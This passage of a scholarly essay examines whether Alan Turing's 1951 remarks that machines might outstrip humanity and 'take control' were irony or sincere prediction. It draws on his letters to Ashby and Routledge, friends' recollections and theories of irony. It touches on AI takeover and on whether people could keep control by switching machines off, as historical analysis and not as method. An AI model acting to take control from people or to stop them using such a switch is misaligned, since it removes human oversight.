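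This is the most convincing evidence that Turing meant to provoke, but it explains his choice of novel better than his prediction. He had known *Erewhon* since his teens, and in 1948, before any of these people attacked him, he had written about the possibility that something else might supersede us. So his critics did not give him the idea of machines as rivals, though they could have prompted him to mention Butler.

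### Two listeners in May 1951

Christopher Strachey was a schoolmaster at Harrow and a computer enthusiast when he heard the May 1951 broadcast. He wrote to Turing straight away. In the letter, which Jones quotes, he called the talk "most stimulating and, I suspect to many people, provocative", but said it fitted extraordinarily well with his own thinking. Most of the four-page letter was about Turing's suggestion that programming a machine to think would be like teaching. Strachey later founded the Programming Research Group at Oxford, and Jones counts the broadcast among Strachey's inspirations.

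Strachey was guessing how other people would react when he used the word "provocative", so it is weaker evidence for this reading than it may seem. He was not shocked himself, and he responded by discussing how to do the work. If Turing wanted to stir up a listener who could help, he succeeded with Strachey through the passage on teaching.

Armstrong, who reviewed the talk for *The Listener* and was disapproving but not frightened, might have been one of the "many people" Strachey had in mind. He was confused for much of the talk, "moved every few minutes to hold up my schoolboy hand" and ask what Turing meant. Jones sympathises, since Turing's talk was the densest of the series.

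In the lines that Jones quotes, Strachey, like Armstrong, doesn't say whether machines would really surpass us. Two listeners out of tens of thousands are too few to show how the audience received the passage, but their responses show no sign of the uproar of 1949. The claim that machines could supersede the human race seems more likely to cause trouble than a remark about sonnets. Perhaps "the next millennium" seemed too distant to upset listeners, or perhaps people who had stayed with Turing through an account of universal machines were not easily outraged.

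### The charge of irresponsibility

If Turing told the public that machines might take over mainly to see how people would react, we can fairly ask whether he should have. Trethowan implied in 1949 that Turing was not a responsible scientist. Mays, the Manchester philosopher who brought up Frankenstein, made a related attack. According to Gonçalves, Mays later recalled that Gilbert Ryle, the editor of *Mind*, asked him in the summer of 1950 to write a reply to Turing's paper for the same issue. Ryle then turned it down as "too polemical".

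In his criticism, published in 1952, Mays also used the phrase "mechanical necromancer", which Gonçalves takes to refer to Turing. But Mays's main complaint, at least in the passages Gonçalves quotes, was about language. He wanted people to call a device that imitates human activities a "robot", and suggested replacing "machine" with a neutral word such as "artifice". A philosopher can compare a phrase to Frankenstein's monster because he thinks its words do not belong together, without expecting machines to hurt anyone.

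In his 1983 biography, *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, Hodges revived Jefferson's comparison of Turing with Shelley, writing that Turing's Shelley-like qualities were "muted by the grin-and-bear-it English sense of humour" and by the conventions of institutional science. In another passage, he wrote that there was "also a Frankenstein" in Turing, "the proud irresponsibility of pure science, concentrated in a single person".

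If humour muted Turing's views, they were more radical than they sounded, and the jokes made them easier to accept. If he was proudly irresponsible, he was willing to say alarming things and let other people worry about them. Gonçalves rejects both descriptions. He argues that Turing's views can hardly have been muted when they appeared in some of Britain's most prominent media, and he points out that Hodges's word "irresponsibility" echoes Trethowan, an opponent.

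The first objection is a good one. In 1949 the joke did not soften the claim about sonnets, and the *British Medical Journal* repeated the joke. The second is weaker, since a critic's word can be accurate. Turing did tell the public that machines might supersede us without suggesting what anyone should do about it. Whether this was irresponsible depends partly on whether he believed it. If he did, he was encouraging work that he thought could end human control. Otherwise, he was alarming people for no good reason, though he can't have alarmed them much because the danger he described was so remote.

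However, in the passages that Gonçalves quotes, Hodges was summing up Turing's character, not discussing the takeover remarks. Jones found only a few sentences about the May 1951 broadcast in Hodges's biography, in which Hodges mostly said that Turing was repeating ideas he had set out elsewhere. That is true of most of the talk, but less true of the takeover passage, which has no counterpart in the 1950 paper.

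Hodges's later writing fits the provocation reading better than the Frankenstein reference in his biography of Turing does. On The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, he calls Turing "controversial and provocative" and says Turing "happily called himself 'a heretic'". He thinks Turing enjoyed dramatising intellectual argument, as Bernard Shaw, whom Turing admired, did in his plays. In his 2008 essay, Hodges calls Turing's "witty talk of Shakespeare and sonnets" "provocative forays" into the arts. Stuart Hampshire, who reviewed the biography for the *London Review of Books*, also had the impression that Turing was "proud to be an odd-man-out".

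But Hodges thinks the provocation had a purpose, and he portrays Turing as someone who enjoyed causing a stir with opinions he held. He explains that Turing's forays into the arts made it clear that he was not limiting intelligence to scientific subjects. He also says that Turing saw the idea of machines rivalling human intelligence as an important conjecture to guide research, not as a dogma. Hodges treats the surpassing of human abilities as "the logical consequence" of that thesis rather than something Turing added to startle people, although he describes only transhumanists as taking it as "a completely serious starting-point".

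### What a propagandist would have left out

Some of what Turing said in 1951 would be strange if he had cared only about the effect on his listeners. His argument in the May 1951 broadcast assumed that calculation could in principle predict how a brain behaves, yet he raised an objection that few of them would have thought of themselves. He mentioned that the physicist Arthur Eddington had used quantum mechanics to argue that no such prediction was possible, even in theory. Hodges notes that this caveat had not been in the 1950 paper, and calls it a "possibly fatal flaw" in the argument.

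He was just as scrupulous in the "Heretical Theory" talk. In a passage that Gonçalves quotes, he said it would be quite easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form its makers had planned. A showman could have used such a trick to amaze people, but Turing ruled it out as "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

Turing wanted people to accept that machines could think, but the takeover passages were likely to make that harder. Many people already disliked the idea, and Turing himself believed that they resisted it partly out of fear for their position. Telling them that machines would end up in control gave them another reason to resist, and it confirmed what Trethowan had been saying. Newman's approach of promising little and beginning with mathematics was far more likely to win over a nervous public or a sceptical professor.

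A defender of the provocation reading can reply that people who are arguing about whether thinking machines would rule us have stopped arguing about whether machines can think. Turing asked the audience of his "Heretical Theory" talk to make this shift when he invited them to assume that the machines were possible and to look at the consequences. He came to *Erewhon* several sentences later, so listeners who worried about it were already taking his main claim for granted.

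That is clever, and Turing may have done it on purpose. But although the reply explains why he talked about consequences, it doesn't explain why he chose one that would put people off. Any striking consequence would have worked as well. If he had described machines that wrote symphonies or cured diseases, his listeners would have accepted the same assumption much more willingly.

Turing may have made the prediction out of mischief. Gandy's and Hodges's accounts of him make this believable, and since he enjoyed being a heretic, he might well have preferred causing a scandal to winning a few converts. Or he may have thought the prediction followed from the rest of his argument and seen no point in hiding it. He could also have had both reasons, as he seems to have had for his remark about sonnets, when he enjoyed teasing Jefferson and also meant what he said about the machine.

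## Whether he spoke differently in private

No record has turned up of Turing soberly repeating his takeover predictions in private, or of him telling a friend that he had only been teasing the BBC's listeners. Either would be evidence of whether he meant them. But enough survives to test the broader claim that his jokes about thinking machines were a performance for the public and that he was serious about the subject among friends.

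The best evidence is in letters from the time, including one Turing wrote in about 1946 to Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist interested in mechanical models of the brain, and one from 1952 to his friend Norman Routledge. Some people who knew Turing wrote down their impressions within about five years of his death in 1954. Others gave their recollections in the 1990s or later, when he was famous and AI was an established field, which may have influenced what they remembered.

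### Building "a brain"

Donald Bayley, an engineer who worked with Turing towards the end of the war, recalled Turing saying that he was building "a brain". Copeland reports this in *The Essential Turing*, based on his interview with Bayley in December 1997, some fifty years later. Copeland quotes only those two words, so we can't tell whether Turing was joking. Bayley could also have picked up the word from the newspapers.

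Donald Michie, a codebreaker at Bletchley Park who later founded a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, told Copeland in the 1990s that Turing had often talked during the war about machines that would solve problems by searching through possible solutions, guided by rules of thumb. Turing also circulated a typed paper on machine intelligence among his colleagues. Nobody has found a copy, but Copeland suggests it was probably about problem-solving and learning from experience.

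The letter to Ashby is much better evidence than either memory, because we have Turing's own words. He told Ashby that in working on the ACE, his computer for the National Physical Laboratory, he was more interested in "producing models of the action of the brain" than in practical computing. At first, he explained, people would use the machine in "an entirely disciplined manner", and it would act like the lower centres of the nervous system. It would follow its instructions even when something had gone wrong, and it would show no originality. But nothing in its construction required people to use it that way. It could try out variations in its behaviour and keep or reject them, and Turing had been "hoping to make the machine do this".

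His reason was the universality he later explained to his radio audience. A brain may learn by growing new connections between its nerve cells. Although the ACE could not grow connections, it could imitate this process by storing a description of them and changing the description. At worst it would be somewhat slower than a machine built for the purpose. Turing therefore advised Ashby to do his experiments on the ACE instead of building such a machine, and offered to help.

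According to ashby.info, Ashby built his own machine anyway, the Homeostat. The site dates Turing's letter to November 1946, while Copeland calls it undated but thinks it is probably from that year. An Archives Hub catalogue entry records that Ashby later wrote to tell Turing the Homeostat was finished, and said he thought the ACE could imitate it. So he had taken Turing's theoretical point seriously.

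The long passage that Copeland prints from Turing's letter contains no jokes. Turing had a motive for stressing his interest in the brain, since he was writing to a brain scientist whom he hoped to attract to his computer. But mentioning that interest was rather indiscreet, because the laboratory was paying for a machine to do calculations. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, describe "a mismatch of visions" between Turing, who wanted to build a brain, and his employers, who wanted one computer to meet the needs of the whole country. When his director, Sir Charles Darwin, announced the ACE on the radio on 9 November 1946, he said it would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines, but Jones notes that he presented it as a tool for mathematics.

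What Turing told Ashby in 1946 differed from what the public heard about the ACE that year. The difference was mostly between Turing and the laboratory, and he did not hide his view from his employers or the public for long. In his design report for the ACE, which he had finished by early 1946, he wrote that the machine could easily play chess badly, and that there were signs it could "display intelligence" if people accepted that it would occasionally make serious mistakes. He made a point similar to the one in his letter to Ashby in public within a few months, when he told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience". By May 1951 he was defending the word "brain" on the radio.

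### Talk among friends

Turing's most frequent hosts in Manchester were Max Newman and his wife, the writer Lyn Irvine. Their son William recalled in Communications of the ACM that Turing often visited their house in Bowdon at weekends in the late 1940s and explored ideas for artificial intelligence research with Max. Irvine became very fond of Turing, and he confided in her.

In a well-known story, Irvine overheard the two men in the garden discussing what machines would eventually do, and Turing said he supposed people would not know how the machine did it. The setting is plausible, but the story is not in Irvine's foreword to *Alan M. Turing*, Sara Turing's 1959 memoir of her son, so it would be unwise to base an argument on its exact wording.

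Even if Irvine heard him correctly, Turing also made much the same point publicly, in the 1950 paper's remark about the ignorant teacher. The remark does not predict that machines will take control. An aircraft does not control its passengers just because they don't understand how it stays up. The story does suggest that Turing could say something unsettling about machines privately to a friend, when he had no audience to shock.

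Turing's conversation with the novelist Alan Garner is closer in date to the takeover passages. Garner was a seventeen-year-old schoolboy in 1951, when he and Turing began training together as runners in the Cheshire lanes. Sixty years later, he recalled that Turing had asked him whether he thought intelligent machinery was possible. Garner ran on in silence for ten minutes and then said no. Turing did not argue, and asked why he was learning classical languages. Their talk on these runs was usually full of wordplay and rude jokes, but Turing seems to have asked this question because he wanted to know the answer, since a man who cared only about provoking people would hardly have accepted the "no" without argument.

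Irvine's 1949 letter to a friend, quoted by William Newman, complicates the other half of the claim, that Turing joked in public. She wrote it about two weeks after *The Times* printed his joke about sonnets. She called the remarks "fantastic" and explained that the newspaper had telegraphed Turing, who had no telephone, asking him to ring its office. He was "wildly innocent about the ways of reporters", she wrote, and stammered badly when nervous or puzzled. She added that seeing the report was "a great shock to him".

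Irvine did not say what shocked Turing. He may have thought the reporter had misquoted him, or been dismayed to see a casual remark in print. He evidently still believed what he had said about sonnets, because he defended it the next year. If Irvine was right about his innocence, he probably talked to the reporter much as he would have talked to anyone, so his most famous public joke was ordinary conversation that a newspaper happened to print. This also makes it less likely that he set out to cause trouble in 1949, though he could still have enjoyed the trouble afterwards.

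William Newman's introduction to the letter shows why it matters when evidence was written. *The Times* had asked Turing to reply to a lecture by Jefferson, but Newman says that Turing attracted the newspaper's attention by giving a talk about the Manchester computer. Newman was a child at the time and was writing some sixty years later. His mother's letter, which she wrote within weeks, gives the correct sequence of events.

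### The jokes he made in private

Turing and his friends joked about thinking machines. The line Newman recorded about proud owners and their funny machines sounds like something Turing would say in casual conversation. Gandy heard him giggle over a text that most of its readers first saw in a serious philosophy journal.

Jefferson, one of Turing's opponents, joked about the subject too. When the Royal Society elected Turing a fellow in March 1951, Jefferson wrote to congratulate him. In the letter, which Gonçalves quotes, he hoped that all Turing's valves were "glowing with satisfaction" and sending messages that seemed to mean pleasure and pride, and added, "but don't be deceived!" Jefferson was making fun of Turing's view of the mind, but he was also repeating his serious objection that a machine could have the signals without the feelings. Hodges's biography, which Gonçalves also quotes,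 reports that Turing used to call Jefferson an "old bumbler" because he had never grasped the idea of the mind as a machine. Turing would have had little reason to be annoyed if he had thought of the whole subject as a game.

The most revealing private joke is in Turing's letter to Routledge, a fellow mathematician who had been at King's College, Cambridge. Gonçalves dates the letter to about mid-February 1952, when Turing was about to plead guilty to what he called "sexual offences" after police had discovered his relationship with a young man. Routledge gave the letter to the college in 1990, according to its catalogue entry for *AMT/D/14a*, and Letters of Note's *Yours in distress* prints the text.

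Turing began with Routledge's question about jobs, then described his own trouble and said he was glad that Routledge had enjoyed "the broadcast", presumably the January 1952 panel discussion in which he and Jefferson took part. He thought Jefferson had been "rather disappointing". He then wrote that he was afraid some people might use the following syllogism in future:

1. "Turing believes machines think"
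2. "Turing lies with men"
3. "Therefore machines do not think"

He signed the letter "Yours in distress".

A syllogism is an argument whose conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises. The joke is that Turing's conclusion obviously doesn't. He expected people to reject what he said about machines because of whom he had slept with. His phrase for this comes from the Old Testament, and he may also have intended it as a pun, since people can ignore the opinions of a man who "lies".

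The form is comic, but he was clearly serious. He was about to become a convicted criminal, and one of his worries was that this would discredit the idea of thinking machines. The first premise, which is how he expected his critics to describe him, is cruder than his published view that machines could one day think. But he let it stand as a fair summary in a letter to a friend whom he had no need to impress or provoke.

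The rest of the letter has a similar tone. Turing wrote that he had always considered this kind of trouble "quite a possibility", though he had usually put the odds at "about 10:1 against". He said that the story of how the police found out was long and fascinating, and that he would have to make it into a short story one day. He added that he would no doubt emerge from it all a different man, "but quite who I've not found out".

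This resembles the way he spoke about the danger from machines in the May 1951 broadcast. In both cases he named something unpleasant, estimated how likely or how distant it was, and made a dry remark about it. The unpleasant thing in the letter had already happened, so at least once Turing used a light tone and a rough estimate to describe something that mattered to him a great deal. That doesn't prove he felt the same about machines, but it makes it hard to argue from his tone that he could not have been serious.

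### How his friends described his humour

Denis Williams, a mathematician and contemporary of Turing's at King's, gave the most direct description of how Turing joked. In a statement that Sara Turing printed in her memoir, and that Gonçalves quotes, Williams wrote that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". As examples, he said that Turing liked to bring an over-serious discussion down to earth with a quick colloquial phrase, and to work out fantastic projects "in mock-serious detail", such as a scheme for faking prehistoric cave paintings.

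If Turing's remark about turning off the power "at strategic moments" was a colloquial phrase meant to lighten a serious discussion, the discussion was still serious. But the cave paintings show that he could also develop an idea at length, with a straight face, without intending to carry it out. A sceptic could say that he did the same with the idea of machines conversing with each other to sharpen their wits.

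But Williams does not suggest that Turing ever seriously argued for faking cave paintings, whereas Turing did seriously argue that machines could learn. If the takeover was a fantasy, Turing attached it to a real research programme. In the same statement, Williams also wrote of Turing that in intellectual matters it was "essential to him that everything should ring true". Williams saw no conflict between this and the jokes, and he was not writing about machines in particular.

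In her foreword, Irvine emphasises Turing's honesty more than his humour, writing that he found the idea of deceiving others "so distasteful" that he assumed almost everyone else did too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly mentions his dislike of "moral or intellectual compromise". If they are right, he is unlikely to have told the public that machines would take control while privately thinking it was nonsense, unless he believed his audience would see the joke. Irony does not deceive people who recognise it, so Irvine's testimony counts more against the view that the predictions were simply a hoax than against Proudfoot's or Gonçalves's readings.

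Irvine was writing a tribute for a book by Turing's mother, and may have made him sound more transparent than he was. He had kept the secrets of Bletchley Park from almost everyone, including his family. Irvine also wrote that his mother and his housemaster had saved him from "a career of scientific pranks", which suggests that he already had a taste for mischief at school.

She did notice that he behaved differently with friends than with most people. With "ninety-nine people out of a hundred", she wrote, he protected himself with an offhand manner and long silences, which he broke with a shrill stammer and a "crowing laugh". In friendly conversation he would sometimes look at his companion "directly and earnestly", and then he seemed completely candid. This is the best evidence that Turing had a distinct private manner. But by her account he was mostly shy with strangers, and she did not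 describe him as joking in public and serious in private.

### The same claims to different audiences

The table sets the two letters beside Turing's better-known statements from the same years.

| Date | Statement | Audience | Tone | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1946 | Letter to Ashby | One scientist | Earnest | A computer can model a brain and try out new behaviour |
| 1947 | Lecture on the ACE | Mathematicians | Earnest, with jokes about the "masters" | Machines can learn, and can take over the work of programming |
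| 1948 | "Intelligent Machinery" | His employers | Mostly sober, with some dry humour | Machines can show intelligence and might rival mankind |
| 1949 | Remarks to *The Times* | Newspaper readers | A prediction, then a joke | Machines may compete with the human intellect on equal terms |
| 1950 | *Mind* paper | Philosophers | Close argument with many jokes | A machine will do well in the imitation game in about fifty years |
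| May 1951 | BBC broadcast | Radio listeners | Argument with a few jokes | Machines might surpass us, probably within a millennium if at all |
| About 1951 | "Heretical Theory" talk | A discussion society, perhaps on the radio | Argument, with jokes at the end | Machines would outstrip us and take control |
| 1952 | Letter to Routledge | A friend | Bitter joke | He "believes machines think" |

This comparison does not support the claim that Turing was serious in private and jocular in public. Of the two private letters in the table, one is the most sober text and the other comes closest to being purely a joke. The public statements all contain serious argument or prediction, and most also contain jokes. His tone seems to have depended on what he was trying to do. He was plain when giving Ashby technical advice, and funny when arguing with people who disagreed with him or, in 1952, when he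 was miserable.

In two private letters written about five years apart, Turing took the same view of machine thought as he did in public. Two letters are a small sample, and a new find could change this conclusion.

No private statement by Turing about machines taking control seems to survive, either in a letter or in a friend's memory of a conversation. His predictions grew bolder between 1946 and 1951, and how bold they were seems to have depended more on the date than on the audience.

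That silence is only weak evidence that he did not take the idea very seriously, and equally weak evidence that he was hiding a fear. If he expected machines to rule the world, he might have mentioned it to his friends, but few of his private remarks about machines survive, and most of those come from people recalling a sentence or two many years later. Newman, who talked to him about machines more than almost anyone, may have heard the prediction and not thought it worth recording.

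The letter to Routledge counts slightly against such a fear. Turing wrote it within about a year of the talks, when he had good reason to be gloomy about the future, but the worry he mentioned about thinking machines was that people would refuse to believe in them.

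## Which sentences are jokes and which are assertions

Turing mixed jokes with serious claims among friends and strangers alike, so we can't tell from his general manner how he meant the takeover passages. Readers have to judge each sentence separately, because a joke about one thing can appear next to a plain statement about another. Philosophers and linguists have several theories of how listeners tell irony from assertion. Most of their examples are short remarks between people who share a situation, so the theories have to be applied with some care to the script of a talk that nobody can now hear.

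### How listeners recognise irony

Later theorists start from the British philosopher Paul Grice's account. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he imagined a man whose close friend has betrayed one of his secrets to a business rival. The man says, "X is a fine friend." His listeners know about the betrayal, and they know he is aware of that. He can't be trying to make them believe what he says, so they look for a related claim he might want to get across, and the most obvious one is the opposite. The speaker is open about not believing his own words.

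Grice later decided that an open falsehood was not enough to make a remark ironic. In an example that Popa-Wyatt discusses in *Pretence and Echo* (2014), two people pass a car with a broken window, and one remarks that all its windows are intact. The other is baffled. The remark is plainly false but not ironic, and Grice thought this was because the speaker expressed no critical attitude, such as contempt or indignation.

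Later theorists disagree about how an ironic speaker picks out the thing he is mocking. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, defended the view that verbal irony is always an echo. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, describes the speaker as tacitly dissociating himself from a thought or remark he attributes to somebody. On this view, someone who remarks on the lovely weather when it is raining is echoing the forecast, or somebody's hopes for the day. Pretence theorists think the speaker "makes as if" to assert or ask something, and expects his audience to see through the pretence and recognise his mocking attitude. Popa-Wyatt combines the two theories, arguing that the speaker pretends to hold one view, perhaps an exaggerated one, in order to echo another that people really do or might hold.

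Two of Popa-Wyatt's examples are useful for reading Turing because they show that a sentence can be partly a joke, or can be a true statement with a joke in what it implies. In the first, a customer complains that a bank clerk "helpfully shut the door in my face". The clerk did shut the door, and only the word "helpfully" is ironic. In the second, somebody says that a hotel room costs a thousand dollars a night but comes with breakfast and half a bottle of Australian champagne. All of that is true, and the speaker is being ironic only about the suggestion that the room is a bargain.

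These theories suggest three tests for a sentence of Turing's:

- **Did he assert it elsewhere without a joke?** An ironic speaker does not believe what he says, so a sober statement of the same claim is evidence against irony.
- **Did he give reasons for it?** A speaker who expects his audience to see through him has little need to argue.
- **Would listeners have taken him to mean something else?** Irony works only if the audience can recognise it. A joke that nobody could spot may be insincere, but it has failed as irony.

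None of the tests is decisive. The professor in *Erewhon* gives pages of reasons for a conclusion that Butler called absurd, so a joke can include detailed reasons. Turing may have believed a claim that he made only once. A provocative speaker could also pass all three tests without believing what he said, because they show only whether he was presenting it as true, which he could have done dishonestly.

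The evidence about listeners is also thin. Sara Turing wrote in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* that, as far as she knew, people generally agreed her son had put his case "very clearly" in the May 1951 broadcast. She reported that her friends thought the speakers in the January 1952 panel discussion had presented the subject "most amusingly". She was not a neutral witness, but she did not describe the May talk as amusing. No listener's reaction to the "Heretical Theory" talk seems to survive, so the third test depends on guessing what a reasonable listener would have thought of that talk.

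### Six claims, one at a time

The table applies the tests to the main claims in the takeover passages. The claims about machines thinking better than us, people feeling humbled and people turning off the power come from the May 1951 broadcast. The others come from the "Heretical Theory" talk.

| Claim | Asserted elsewhere without a joke? | Reasons given? | Would listeners have heard something else? | Result |
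|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines might think better than we do | Yes, in 1948 and 1950 | Yes: no human ability is out of reach | Unlikely | Assertion that it is possible |
| We should feel humbled | Yes, in similar words about human pride | Yes: we would have lost our superiority | Unlikely | Assertion, though perhaps about other people's feelings |
| We could turn off the power | No | No | They might have smiled, but would have understood it literally | A real possibility in joking words |
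| Intellectuals would keep busy | Only for the early years of computing | Yes: they would have to keep up with the machines | Yes, because the comfort is false | Ironic reassurance that depends on a serious forecast |
| Machines would soon outstrip us | Not the "soon" | Yes: they would not die, and could learn from each other | Possibly, given the jokes around it | Probably an assertion |
| Machines would take control | No | Only for their becoming cleverer | Possibly, because of *Erewhon* | Uncertain, but closer to an assertion |

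The claim that machines might think better than we do is the one we can most safely read as an assertion. In the 1950 paper, while discussing the limits that mathematical logic places on machines, Turing allowed that some people might outdo a particular machine, but he added that there could be "other machines cleverer again, and so on." He was answering a technical objection and had no reason to tease anyone. In the "Heretical Theory" talk, he added the prediction that machines would overtake us quickly.

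The line about intellectuals works like the remark about the hotel room. If machines did surpass us, people trying to keep up with them really would have plenty to do, but Turing is being ironic when he presents this as good news.

The sentence about control is the hardest to classify. Turing made the claim only once and gave no reason why cleverer machines would be in charge. The sentence also ends with the name of a comic novel, which gave his audience some excuse for hearing a joke. But anyone who calls it ironic has to say what Turing meant instead. An ironic speaker usually means the opposite of what he says, which here would be that machines will never take control. Nothing in the talk prepares listeners for that claim, and the sentences just before this one all lead toward machines taking control.

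Proudfoot and Gonçalves give better accounts of Turing's message. Proudfoot thinks it was that human beings are not exceptional, and Gonçalves thinks it was that powerful intellectuals would lose their position. Both messages depend on machines being able to at least rival us, so even on these readings Turing meant much of what he said literally. But neither message requires the machines to be in control, so that part could have been exaggeration.

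Turing was undoubtedly being ironic in 1950 when he stated the "Heads in the Sand" objection as if he held it: "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." This is exactly the kind of pretence the theorists describe. He put the words in quotation marks, gave the objection an insulting name and suggested consolation instead of a reply, so it is clear that he did not share it. The sentence about control has no such signs of irony, unless the mention of *Erewhon* is one.

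The wording alone would not have shown that Turing was mocking, because a year later he used the same phrase, "hope and believe", apparently in earnest. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he told his listeners, "I certainly hope and believe that no great efforts will be put into" giving machines human bodies.

The broadcast has its own clear example of irony, and it mocks people who said there was nothing to worry about, not people who were afraid of machines. When Turing mentioned the "grain of comfort" that speakers usually offer, he was echoing them. One of his examples, that a machine could not be influenced by sex appeal, is very close to Jefferson's claim that no mechanism could "be charmed by sex", which Turing had quoted in the 1950 paper. He made this sort of comfort sound silly by putting that example between writing good English and smoking a pipe, and then refused to offer it.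 This fits Sperber and Wilson's theory well, since he attributed a thought to others and dissociated himself from it.

Turing's question "and then where should we be?" may also be an echo, as Armstrong thought in the review that Jones found. But an echo is ironic only if the speaker rejects the thought being echoed, and Turing had just said that one could see many unpleasant features in the idea. He seems to have been repeating a worry that he found understandable.

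### What the hedges do

At the start of the takeover passage in the "Heretical Theory" talk, Turing assumes "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines are possible. He believed they were, and was only asking the doubters in his audience to grant him the point, although people often use the phrase about things they do not believe.

This matters because everything after the phrase is conditional. In outline, Turing said that if intelligent machines are possible and people build them, they will probably outstrip us, and we should then have to expect them to take control. A person can accept this conditional without expecting any of it to happen. But Turing accepted that intelligent machines are possible, and he told his radio audience that he was "inclined to believe" that somebody would find the program for a thinking machine. If he believed both the condition and the conditional,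 he was committed to the conclusion, whether or not he stated it outright.

Turing hedged each step of the prediction, which leaves open how strongly he was committed to it. He was *inclined* to believe that somebody would find the program, it seemed *probable* to him that machines would then outstrip us, and after that we should have to *expect* them to take control. He gave no figures, but suppose, as an illustration, that he thought each of the three steps had an 80 per cent chance, assuming the one before it. The chance of all three would be about 51 per cent. Somebody could therefore sincerely make every statement in the passage and still think it roughly an even bet that machines would ever be in control.

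"We should have to expect the machines to take control" is also weaker than "the machines will take control". A doctor who says, "Without treatment we should have to expect a relapse", is serious, but she is saying what the evidence would oblige her to expect in certain circumstances, not that the patient will relapse. Turing's "at some stage" weakens the claim further, because it sets no date by which he could be shown to be mistaken.

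Turing hedged in the same way about things he plainly believed, so his caution does not show that he was less than serious. After giving his end-of-century prediction in the broadcast, he added, "This only represents my opinion; there is plenty of room for others." He had introduced the talk's thesis as the view that calling computers brains was "not altogether unreasonable".

Hedging is also an odd way to mock people's fear of machines. Mockery would normally exaggerate the threat, but Turing toned it down with "if it comes at all" and "remote but not astronomically remote". Understatement can be ironic, as in Grice's example of saying that a man who has smashed all the furniture was "a little intoxicated", but that works because the listeners have seen the furniture. Turing's listeners had no obvious fact to compare his words with, so most of them could only take his caution at face value.

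### Why the dates do not contradict each other

In his May 1951 broadcast, Turing put thinking machines about fifty years away and the danger from them as much as a thousand years away, but the two dates are for different events. He expected that by the end of the century a machine could pass for human in typed conversation. A machine could do that and still be much less intelligent than the person questioning it. The danger was that machines might become more intelligent than human beings in general. His 1952 estimate, for a test with no limit on the questions, lies between the two dates, and he gave no date for machines taking control.

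Turing said that the danger, if it came at all, would "almost certainly" come "within the next millennium". This sets an outer limit, though it is easy to misread as a forecast that the danger was a thousand years off. Machines surpassing us in 2100 would fit his statement, although his calling the danger "remote" suggests that he did not expect it very soon.

The two talks still seem partly inconsistent. In the "Heretical Theory" talk, Turing thought it "would not take long" for machines to outstrip us once "the machine thinking method had started". If the method started when machines could hold a convincing conversation, which he estimated would be around 2000, they should have overtaken us not long afterwards, and the radio talk's limit of a thousand years would be oddly long. Perhaps he thought that imitating conversation fell well short of the "machine thinking method", or perhaps he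 was more cautious on the radio. He may also have changed his mind between the talks, but nobody knows which came first, so we can't say in which direction.

Turing offered no calculation for the thousand years, which is a round number. For the imitation game, he had estimated how much storage the machine would need and how fast people could write its program. He had evidently thought much harder about when machines could pass for people than about when they would become more capable. The thousand-year figure therefore fits a sincere guess better than a considered forecast, though the lack of a calculation doesn't make it a joke.

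### The power switch

Turing's remark about turning off the power is the one most likely to get a laugh, mostly because of the words "at strategic moments". They make pulling out a plug sound like military strategy, and suggest that humans can hold their own against a superior mind only by cutting off its electricity whenever it is about to win. The joke is at the expense of human dignity, and it is confined to that phrase, much as the bank customer's irony is confined to "helpfully".

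Turning off the power would have stopped any computer of 1951. Turing mentioned it as an example of how people might stay in charge, not as a precaution he recommended, and by writing "even if we could" he left open whether they would manage it. He didn't discuss who would control the switch or whether a clever machine might stop them from using it. He said that we would feel humbled even in the comfortable case where we kept control.

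The remark is a joke about a precaution, with the serious point that being in control of something is different from being superior to it. This makes the prediction in the "Heretical Theory" talk look less secure. In the broadcast, Turing allowed that machines might become more intelligent than we are and that we might still keep them subservient. In "Heretical Theory", he went from greater intelligence to control with a "therefore" and did not mention the switch. He had seen the gap between the two, at least around the time of the talks, but did nothing there to close it. He may have thought that people would not be able to keep using the switch forever, which would fit "at some stage". Or he may have cared less about the logic of his last sentence than about its effect.

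### Telepathy as a check on the method

Another passage in the 1950 paper can strike a modern reader as a joke. The last of the nine objections Turing considered was that people might have extrasensory perception and machines might not. He wrote that such phenomena seem to deny all our usual scientific ideas, and added, "How we should like to discredit them!" Unfortunately, he said, the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, was "overwhelming". He thought anyone who accepted it would not need to go much further to believe in "ghosts and bogies".

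Turing then considered how telepathy would affect the imitation game. The interrogator holds up a playing card that neither competitor can see and asks for its suit. The man is a good telepath and gets 130 right out of 400. The machine can only guess and gets 104, so the interrogator can tell them apart. But if the machine guesses with a random number generator, the interrogator might unconsciously influence the generator by psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things with the mind, and the machine would then do better than chance. Turing wrote that "with ESP anything may happen" and proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

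Parts of this passage are surely playful. Hodges notes on *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* that Turing "poked fun at religion" in the same paper, and Turing could also have been poking fun at psychical research here. This may have been one of the passages that made him giggle when he read the paper to Gandy.

On the tests, though, the claim about telepathy looks earnest. Turing gave the statistics as his reason for it, although he named no experiments. He also chose his figures like someone who took the statistics seriously. With four suits, a person guessing at random would get about 100 cards right out of 400. A score of 104 is ordinary luck, but luck would produce 130 or more less than once in a thousand attempts. Turing gave his telepath a modest but steady advantage, like those that J. B. Rhine of Duke University had been reporting from card-guessing experiments since the 1930s,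 whereas a writer who was joking would more likely have had the telepath name every card.

Readers in 1950 would not have found it obvious, either, that he meant something else. Some philosophers and scientists of the time took experiments on telepathy seriously, and it became clear only later that other researchers could not reliably repeat them. Grice's kind of irony needs a statement that speaker and audience both know to be false. The claim about telepathy sounds like a joke now largely because educated readers have stopped believing the evidence. The reverse can happen with the claim that machines will take control, which would have sounded more fantastic in 1951 than it does today.

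Turing called the objection from telepathy "quite a strong one" and admitted that his first reply, that science gets along well enough by ignoring telepathy, was "rather cold comfort". He had nothing obvious to gain by pretending to be impressed by an argument against his own position. Most likely he was impressed, and joked about it because he found it awkward.

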